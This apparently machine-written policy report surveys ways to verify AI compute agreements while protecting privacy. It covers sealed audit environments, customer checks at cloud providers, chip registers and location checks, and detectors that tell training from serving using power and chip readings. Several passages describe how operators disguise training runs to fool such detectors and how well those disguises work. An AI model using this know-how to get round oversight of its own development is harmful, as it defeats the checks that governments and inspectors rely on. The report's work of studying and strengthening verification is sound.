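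The clearing house would also need to know which orders came from the same customer. Many laboratories study the same viruses, so several suppliers will often receive legitimate orders for pieces of the same one. If 50 laboratories each ordered a different piece of a virus in the same month, a system that ignored customers would treat them as a single order for most of the virus. Suppliers could also submit hashes of customers' names, but "Univ. of Leeds" and "University of Leeds" have completely different hashes. Private matching would work much better if every customer had a standard identifier.

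The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a U.S. Senate bill, would require that suppliers be able to submit information about orders for potential sequences of concern to a system that detects divided orders. The Department of Commerce or an independent organisation could run the system. Submissions would have to be "privacy-preserving", a term the bill does not define, and the public could not obtain customers' details through freedom-of-information requests. Commerce would have a year after enactment to write the rules.

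The bill would leave most orders out of the mechanism, which is good for privacy. But much would depend on how suppliers decide which short pieces of DNA are potential sequences of concern. No such clearing house appears to operate across the industry yet.

Keyed hashes might also make suppliers' archives of past orders less useful to a thief. SecureDNA's developers suggest storing orders as hashes, changing the keys regularly, and dividing the old keys among trusted parties who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check past orders against a hazard nobody had recognised at the time.

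### Information barriers and managed access

Arms control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it out of sight, and shows the inspector only a result such as pass or fail.

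*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs a single operation on a compressed radiation measurement.

The host country may worry that the device leaks secrets, while the inspector may worry that someone has rigged it to pass anything. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

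The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements takes a less technical approach, called *managed access*. A host government can cover equipment, put away documents or keep inspectors out of a particular area to protect commercial or security secrets, but it must still let the IAEA do what is necessary to check for undeclared nuclear activities. Managed access gives inspectors more freedom than an information barrier, which shows only the result it was designed to show. Inspectors on site can see that the host has covered something and ask about it.

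### Banks that analyse payments together

A launderer may spread payments over several banks, but banks are reluctant to show each other their customers' accounts and are often not allowed to. With *federated learning*, each bank trains a detection model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines.

Swift, the network that carries messages about international payments, tested this with 13 banks in 2025, using a shared model. The model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. This is encouraging, but the shared model was trained on ten million artificial transactions, and fraud is easier to detect than laundering.

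Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements, reported in 2023 that analysing payments across banks and countries found more money laundering, with fewer false alarms, than analysing each bank's payments separately. The project used artificial data, in which the researchers knew who the launderers were. Without that knowledge, real banks would find it much harder to tell whether a shared model was any better.

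In 2020, five Dutch banks started a joint venture, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, which pooled real transactions from their business customers, with codes in place of names. Codes protect customers less than encryption does, because an unusual pattern of payments can identify a business. When the Dutch government proposed a law to extend joint monitoring, the country's data protection authority warned that it would lead to mass surveillance by banks. The banks wound down the venture after the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering rules restricted this kind of sharing.

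### Auditing AI computation in a sealed environment

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a system for two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. Inspectors need to know what a data centre has computed. Its operator wants to protect its models, its training data and its customers' conversations. The system has four steps:

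1. **Record the evidence.** Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, and calculate hashes of it.
2. **Commit to it.** The taps send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the readable data, but cannot alter it later without changing its hash.
3. **Sample at random.** The inspectors choose some of the hashes, perhaps much later, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. An operator who can't do so fails the audit.
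4. **Evaluate in isolation.** The data goes into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the recorded calculation and check whether it broke the rules. A short verdict leaves only if they agree.

The operator and the inspectors do not have to trust the same chip, which avoids the main difficulty with information barriers. But they still need guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody has tampered with the equipment.

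Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided they recognise every violation in the records they check. This chance does not depend on the size of the data centre.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% do |
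|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

These odds apply only to work the taps have recorded. An undeclared data centre has no taps, so inspectors would have to find it by other means.

Inspectors could also make it harder to hide work inside a monitored data centre by filling the servers' memory with random data and demanding pieces of it at short notice. A server that answers correctly and quickly enough has no memory left for anything else. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours, so inspectors could not do this often without disrupting the operator's business.

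### Cost, exact repetition and false alarms

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. Some parts of the system are already in commercial use. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and record trading traffic. Other parts still need basic engineering, and Cankaya has not settled how to install the sealed computers or supply them with power securely.

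Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, and the actual cost is unknown. Cankaya's estimate for the network taps depends on how much data flows in and out of an AI data centre, which needs further research.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove a calculation was correct without revealing the data, could one day replace the sealed computers. The method is still slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The same chip can do the processing itself in under a second. The 3,000 checks in the last row of the table would take one such chip about 28 days, which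 is practical for sampling but far too slow for checking everything.

The sealed computers also have to reproduce the original calculation exactly. This is hard because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. AI chips perform trillions of such operations in parallel, so an honest operator could fail an audit over a rounding difference. An audit that allowed for such differences would leave some room for cheating.

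Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce exactly the output of a small model, Qwen3 4B, during inference, meaning the use of a finished model. A frontier training run would be much harder to reproduce because thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap much faster connections inside it. A detector that used only power meters and chip readings would not require repeating the calculation exactly, but it would reveal far less about it.

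False alarms may be the most serious difficulty. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a false positive rate of one in a million would produce at least one false alarm daily. An anomaly could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every anomaly as a violation, and would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse.

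Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate an anomaly, with the operator disclosing more at each stage. Cankaya does not specify the stages in the draft, and they may be as hard to negotiate as the agreement itself, because an operator would have to reveal its most sensitive data just when the other side suspects it of cheating.

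### What someone still has to see

Hiding data from the checker protects customers' privacy but does not make the check more accurate. In its trial, SecureDNA flagged or denied about 13 in every 1,000 sequences, and it would have flagged or denied the same ones if everyone could have read them. The customers who ordered the rest benefit because the screening service never sees their sequences. Someone at the supplier still has to open every flagged order.

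Customer screening also requires the supplier to know who the buyer is, both to check sanctions lists and to ship the order. A certificate from a biosafety officer can replace some questions about a project, but it still identifies the laboratory. The U.S. Senate bill would reduce how much customers have to reveal by exempting clearly harmless sequences from customer screening. It would also let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record.

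A secret hazard list is harder to scrutinise than a public one. A researcher whose order matches a secret entry may not be able to find out why it matched, and outsiders cannot tell whether the list omits a serious danger or includes something for commercial or political reasons. This is not yet a problem for SecureDNA's customers, because all the entries are public hazards and the supplier can see which one an order matched. It could become one if the developers added newly discovered dangers they did not want to publicise.

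The bill would let the public recommend changes to the list confidentially, but it would also let officials add provisional entries through a faster procedure. Whoever keeps a secret list could publish a hash of each version, much as the AI operator in Cankaya's scheme commits to its records. A reviewer allowed to read the list could then confirm which entries were in force when a supplier refused an order.

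## What records would show a covert frontier training run?

An audit such as Cankaya's can cover only computing that somebody has recorded. A frontier training run needs so much equipment that chip makers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and builders all record parts of it in their normal business. How useful those records are depends on who is hiding the run and where.

### What a frontier run needs in late 2026

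The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers seldom publish the figure, but at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

Legal thresholds are lower. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Epoch AI dates the first model above that threshold to February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

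Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour, so they can estimate a customer's compute from its invoices. A formula that Epoch AI uses to estimate training costs gives the relationship:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a standard unit. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives 100 days as a typical length for a run. Finishing in that time would take about 29,000 H100s.

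A provider can also use its invoices to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 28.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 100%, it would be just over 10²⁶, or twice that if the chips used less precise numbers. But the invoice doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or ran a chatbot.

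The table shows what a 100-day run at the threshold would need. It assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The construction cost comes from Epoch AI's figures for a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

| Need | Amount for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 H100s or equivalent | Sales records, export licences, customs papers, cloud invoices |
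| Money | About $140 million to rent, or $1.5 billion to build | Bank payments, loans, company accounts |
| Electricity | 32 to 46 megawatts | Supply contracts, meter readings, permits for gas turbines |
| Buildings | Part of a large data centre | Land and building permits, satellite images, orders for cooling equipment |
| Staff | Hundreds, judging by earlier models | Payroll, job advertisements, site access logs |

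The largest runs need several times as much. The most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The run that used the most power drew over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*.

A run at the legal threshold is much easier to overlook than it was a few years ago, because data centres have grown quickly. The largest had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The run in the table would have used less than 4% of the 2026 site's capacity.

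### Finding the buildings

Outsiders can estimate a large data centre's capacity from public records and images. TechSpot describes how Epoch AI's researchers did this for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, using land-use maps, permits for natural gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

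Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its tracker covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. Much of the rest may be in smaller or less publicised buildings rather than deliberately hidden. But Epoch AI finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, and then studies images of them. This works well when companies publicise their data centres, but it is little evidence that Epoch AI would find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

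### Customers, companies and states

A rogue customer of a public cloud can lie about its identity and purpose, but the provider knows how many chips it rents and for how long. The customer also has to pay the provider. This case most resembles banking, and it is where ordinary business records are most useful.

A company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to invoice it, so some of the leading developers are easier to check than others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips their parent companies own.

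A large developer can also hide a run among its other work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy less than 2% of its chips for 100 days. Watching only the famous laboratories would not be enough, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to other users.

A state with a secret site can classify its own records and order its banks and electricity companies to keep quiet. The records most likely to expose the site are held by foreign chip suppliers, shippers and intelligence services.

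### Customer checks for cloud providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States adapt banks' customer screening for cloud computing providers. The checks would apply only to customers above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, which only a handful of models would have met. Providers would track each customer's total compute use and begin the checks before it reached the threshold.

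The provider would then verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as those who had unexplained funding or were on an export blacklist. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time.

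Checks on cloud access have one clear advantage over export controls: a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government has little control over who ends up with it, as Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

The customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Heavy compute use alone doesn't show that a customer is training a model, because running one for users can also take a lot of compute. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the provider already knows, such as the type of cluster and how its chips are connected.

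Banking also offers a lesson about enforcement. From 1972 until 1985, American regulators did little to enforce the cash-reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a narrower version, limited to foreign customers. Its reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The proposed rule would also have required providers to verify these customers' identities. That requirement rested on an earlier order, from 2021, but Commerce does not appear to have finalized it either.

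Providers still collect much of the information for their own purposes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could estimate both the size of a job and its type, such as training or inference, from information that is not confidential. As Seferis and Fist summarise that work, providers already record:

- the number and type of chips a customer reserves, and for how long
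- the traffic between computers, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and energy use
- in some cases, how hard each chip is working.

Compute providers keep customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, but do not collect their code or training data. Seferis and Fist regard these records as already close to a customer check. That seems too generous. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that American providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity, and the name on an account is reliable only to the extent that someone has checked it.

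### Adding up one customer's jobs

A compute threshold encourages structuring, which means splitting up activity to stay below the threshold, just as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did. Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably detect a training run that a customer has divided among accounts or companies.

The argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers can measure each job without reading its contents, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, using codes in place of names if necessary. It also assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because taking longer would leave it too far behind.

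The method first sorts jobs into training, possible training and other work, using the customer's own description and three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between computers. It then adds up the jobs that may belong together and compares the total with the legal threshold. If the total exceeds it, someone inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist find that this would catch every kind of structuring they considered under current training methods.

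That result is theoretical. They did not run the method on real workloads, so its detection probability and false positive rate have not been measured. They note that the public datasets available for such a test do not resemble frontier training. They deliberately accept extra false alarms, arguing that inspections would be rare because few companies can afford frontier training.

The number of inspections may be higher than expected. The proposed threshold for initial sorting is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the legal one. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer would reach it after spending about $1.4 million, and many ordinary companies spend that much. Most of these customers would never come close to the legal threshold, but the system would still have to keep track of them.

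The assumption of fewer than ten providers also looks doubtful now. Epoch AI's data, which cover less than half of the world's AI compute, suggest that by mid-2026 at least eight companies that rent out AI chips had a site large enough for the run in the table. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter, but each extra provider, including those in China, has to join the reporting system, and one large provider that stays out would leave a serious gap.

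Providers would also have to recognise the same customer in each other's records. DNA suppliers face the same problem when a customer splits an order among them. Shell companies make this harder. Egan and Heim expected providers to check owners against government registers, but US companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN. American competition law may limit what rival providers can tell each other, so Egan and Heim also asked the government for guidance on this.

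Technical progress could undermine the method even if everyone took part. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and more customers would exceed it. Advances in distributed training, the subject of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), could also make related jobs much harder to connect.

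A rogue actor might not need a training run if developers publish powerful models for anyone to download. Seferis and Fist note that removing such a model's safety training can be easy and cheap.

They count the method as a success if it delays a rogue developer by three years or more, because frontier models will have advanced by then. That is reasonable if the concern is a competitor gaining a lead, but less reassuring if the concern is a model that can help build a weapon, since it would still be dangerous when out of date.

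### Accounting for a company's own chips

Egan and Heim suggest that technology companies that own enough compute might keep the same records as cloud providers. An inspector could not simply trust these records, because the company would be reporting on itself.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter approach called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify part of it, for example by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

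Accounting for chip-hours works much better for a small operator than for a large one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours to account for over 100 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 70 million of them, or 29%, which is hard to hide in the accounts. A company with 1.7 million H100s has about 4 billion chip-hours over the same period, and the same run would take 1.7%. Idle time and broken equipment could easily exceed that.

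Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, where a bomb's worth of plutonium is smaller than the measurement error. Inspectors of a very large AI company would probably need to monitor each of its clusters separately.

### Registers, location checks and smuggling

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate could register each one at the factory and follow it from there. Data centres are easier to hide, and several may be able to work together as one. A register would also have an advantage over nuclear accounting, because inspectors can count chips exactly.

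Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but the owner or its government has to let them in.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the region without identifying the building, which protects the owner's privacy to some extent. Scher and Thiergart warn that the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Older chips would need an extra processor.

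The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and there is evidence of large-scale smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of NBC reporting. The Commerce Department said in June that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

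The charges are still allegations, but $2.5 billion would pay for about 50,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle's cost per chip, more than enough for the run in the table.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic inspections.

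Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, while nuclear inspections can be. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long for the pace of AI development.

The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Three security companies that develop location technology,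 and would profit from the bill, have written to Congress in support of it.

Congress may add the bill to its annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the location checks become law, they will cover only chips abroad, so they would not help find a covert run in the United States.

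### Which evidence helps against whom

Baker and colleagues propose six verification methods, three of which rely on people and three on equipment. Security features built into the chips could log each chip's activity. Network taps, which Cankaya's scheme also uses, would let inspectors compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. Inspectors could also use sensors such as power meters to check whether the declared work adds up to the total. Baker and colleagues call all six methods layers, because each could eventually verify compliance on its own and would back up the others if they failed.

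They also separate checking that declared computing follows the rules from checking that no computing is undeclared. The second task includes finding hidden data centres, and a tap or a power meter can't help until someone has found the building. Nobody has measured how well the layers would work against each kind of rogue actor, so the table gives rough judgements. Its first two rows are business and supply-chain records, and the other six are the layers.

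| Evidence | Hidden cloud customer | Company's own data centre | Secret state site | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices and customer checks | Strong | Only if the company rents its chips | None | Providers keep invoices; no US rule requires the proposed checks |
| Chip registers and location checks | Weak | Show how many chips it has | Useful if the chips are imported | Export controls in force; location checks in a bill; registers proposed |
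| Security features in chips | Useful | Useful | Only if the chips have them | Some in use; versions for verification need research |
| Network taps | Useful if the provider agrees | Strong | None until found | Proposed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Useful if the provider agrees | Useful | None until found | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers | Useful | Strong | Possible, but dangerous for them | Some legal protection in force |
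| Staff interviews | Useful | Useful | Only if the state allows them | Proposed; need no new technology |
| National intelligence | Some | Some | Often the best chance | Agencies exist; no AI inspectorate to receive tips |

Baker and colleagues think the three technical layers need substantial research and testing before they could stop determined states from getting around them. *Governing AI* proposals often omit this step.

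*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys policies that rely on controlling compute and finds that they assume, but do not demonstrate, that certain hardware measures are feasible.

A state that makes its own chips is the hardest case, because foreign suppliers have no sales to record. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July, Horinger has about 77,000. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under six weeks. Horinger is publicly known, but a hidden site of the same size would not appear in any register of imported chips, so inspectors would have to rely on satellite images,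 informants and intelligence to find it.

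## Can power meters and chip readings tell training from other computing?

After inspectors find a large data centre, they still have to work out what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for its users, and an agreement might forbid the first while allowing the second. Several studies from 2026 tested whether physical readings such as power draw can tell the two apart without exposing the operator's data. These readings usually can when nobody disguises the training, and most disguises researchers tried either failed or wasted a lot of compute. But the studies used single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data, and none measured a frontier cluster.

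### The rhythm of training

A frontier training run divides its data among thousands of chips. Each chip uses its share to calculate how the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The chips then pause to exchange results, so that they all start the next round with the same updated model. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly during such a pause. A job on 50,000 chips might therefore swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

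One round typically takes about a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the calculating phase at 55% to 80% of each round. The power swings are large enough to worry grid engineers. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes sustained swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds.

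Chips that serve users don't rise and fall in power together like this. Requests arrive at random, and each server keeps regrouping them as some finish and others come in. Suppose each of 10,000 chips varies in power draw by 300 watts. If they all rise and fall together, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically varies by √10,000 × 300 watts, or 30 kilowatts. A large training run should therefore stand out more clearly than a small one.

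Training also looks different from serving when measured on a single chip. After processing some text, a chip in training works backwards through the model to find how each weight affected the result, then updates the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as much calculation as processing the text. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update draws noticeably less power than the other steps and seems to be the most recognisable part of training.

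### Three places to measure

Inspectors could read the counters inside each chip, clamp a probe around the cable that powers it, or put a meter on the building's electricity supply.

| Measurement point | What it shows | What inspectors have to trust | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and other readings, about once a second | The chip, and the operator's software that reports the readings | A secure data connection to every chip |
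| Probe on the board's power cable | Current into one chip, up to millions of readings a second | Their own probe | Physical access to every board, probably with staff on site |
| Meter at the building's supply | Total power, several readings a second | Their own meter | One or a few points per site |

The counters are the cheapest option because Nvidia already builds them into its chips. But an operator who controls the software could report false values, and improving the detector would not reveal this. Inspectors can avoid this problem with the probe and the meter, which they own, if they can protect the equipment from tampering.

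A probe that takes many readings per second may reveal more than an operator should have to disclose. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model and users' text. Inspectors may not need such detailed readings. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings per second by a factor of 256, their detector's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

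All three methods work only at sites that inspectors have already found.

### Counters on the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine counters during 1,404 runs of training, serving and non-AI work on nine models of Nvidia chip. They used these recordings to build a classifier of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a chip was training during a 30-second window.

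The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a detection probability of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. Given examples from eight chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, a model not included in those examples. Reading the counters does not slow the chip down, whereas a more detailed profiling method that Rahman and Tajdari cite makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

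A false positive rate of 3.06% is still high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that serves users all day would set off about 88 false alerts. Comparing many chips would help only if their errors were independent, and chips that serve the same model would probably produce errors at the same time. The rate comes from a deliberately varied collection of workloads, so it might be higher or lower in an ordinary data centre.

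Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier and improving it in response. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after giving it examples of the other 19, and on average it detected 92% of the disguised training. It detected only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases, which came from testers who could study its inner workings. Once it had examples of a particular disguise, it detected training disguised that way every time.

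The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, which is the result most relevant to frontier training. Those tests used at most eight chips, though, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

One small experiment supports measuring in more than one place. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug that recorded its total power use. Some methods of disguising training made the computer's main processor work much harder, and the plug recorded the extra power use that the AI chip's counters missed.

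### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had no examples of.

They recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises. The classifier recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of them. It recognised the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for detecting when the weights change. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 100-day run on the same chips would take 139 to 326 days.

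The examples of serving covered only the stage when a model reads a prompt, not when it writes an answer, which may limit how well the results carry over. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two published versions of the classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One missed a disguised training run completely, and the other flagged all the ordinary prompt reading as training. Kimpson's recordings used a much smaller model and different equipment settings, so this is not a fair test of the original accuracy. But it suggests that inspectors would need to recheck the error rates at each new site.

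To use Kimpson's own detector, inspectors first record the chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared. The detector then flags anything that looks different, whether or not it resembles training. Because it needs no examples of disguises, new ones should be less likely to evade it. In Kimpson's tests, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

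The false-alarm result rests on little data, because the chip was serving the model for only about half an hour of that time. The true rate during serving could be as high as about six alarms an hour. The test also used only one chip and one small model. A company that serves many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method would work in that case.

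An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector stayed in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recording. With a badly assembled reference, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly check that the detector responds to work they know is training. A detector that passes this check could still miss other hidden training.

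### A meter at the building's supply

A building meter shows only the chips' total power draw, so detection relies on the rhythm that chips share during a large training run. That rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its frequency drifts.

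Their detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency from about one cycle every three seconds to nearly two per second. It then looks for a strong rhythm whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Training produces such a rhythm, but power use during serving varies too irregularly to do so.

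The detector flagged at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute window, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second; with one reading a second, detection fell to about a third. Ordinary electricity meters that record a total every half hour would be useless for this.

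All of these power readings were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements. They had to build their own model of serving, and have not checked that model against real readings. The 96% and 1% figures are therefore predictions about real data centres, and companies rarely publish the power records needed to test them.

Other cyclic loads also trigger the detector. The team simulated several, including an ordinary program that repeats a calculation, a power controller that oscillates, and user requests that arrive in regular bursts. Classifiers that combined the detector's score with other features of the power trace misclassified each as training at least 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to sites without such loads. Inspectors could list the harmless cyclic loads at each site, but they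 would need access to the equipment to do so.

Some data centres may also hide the rhythm unintentionally, because they smooth their power draw to protect the grid. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that does this for each rack. In a test, a sudden 80% fall in a rack's power reached the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds, which would largely flatten a rhythm of about one second. Where batteries do the smoothing, inspectors could put the meter between the batteries and the chips. None of the detector studies measured a real cluster that smooths its power.

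### Three false alarms a day

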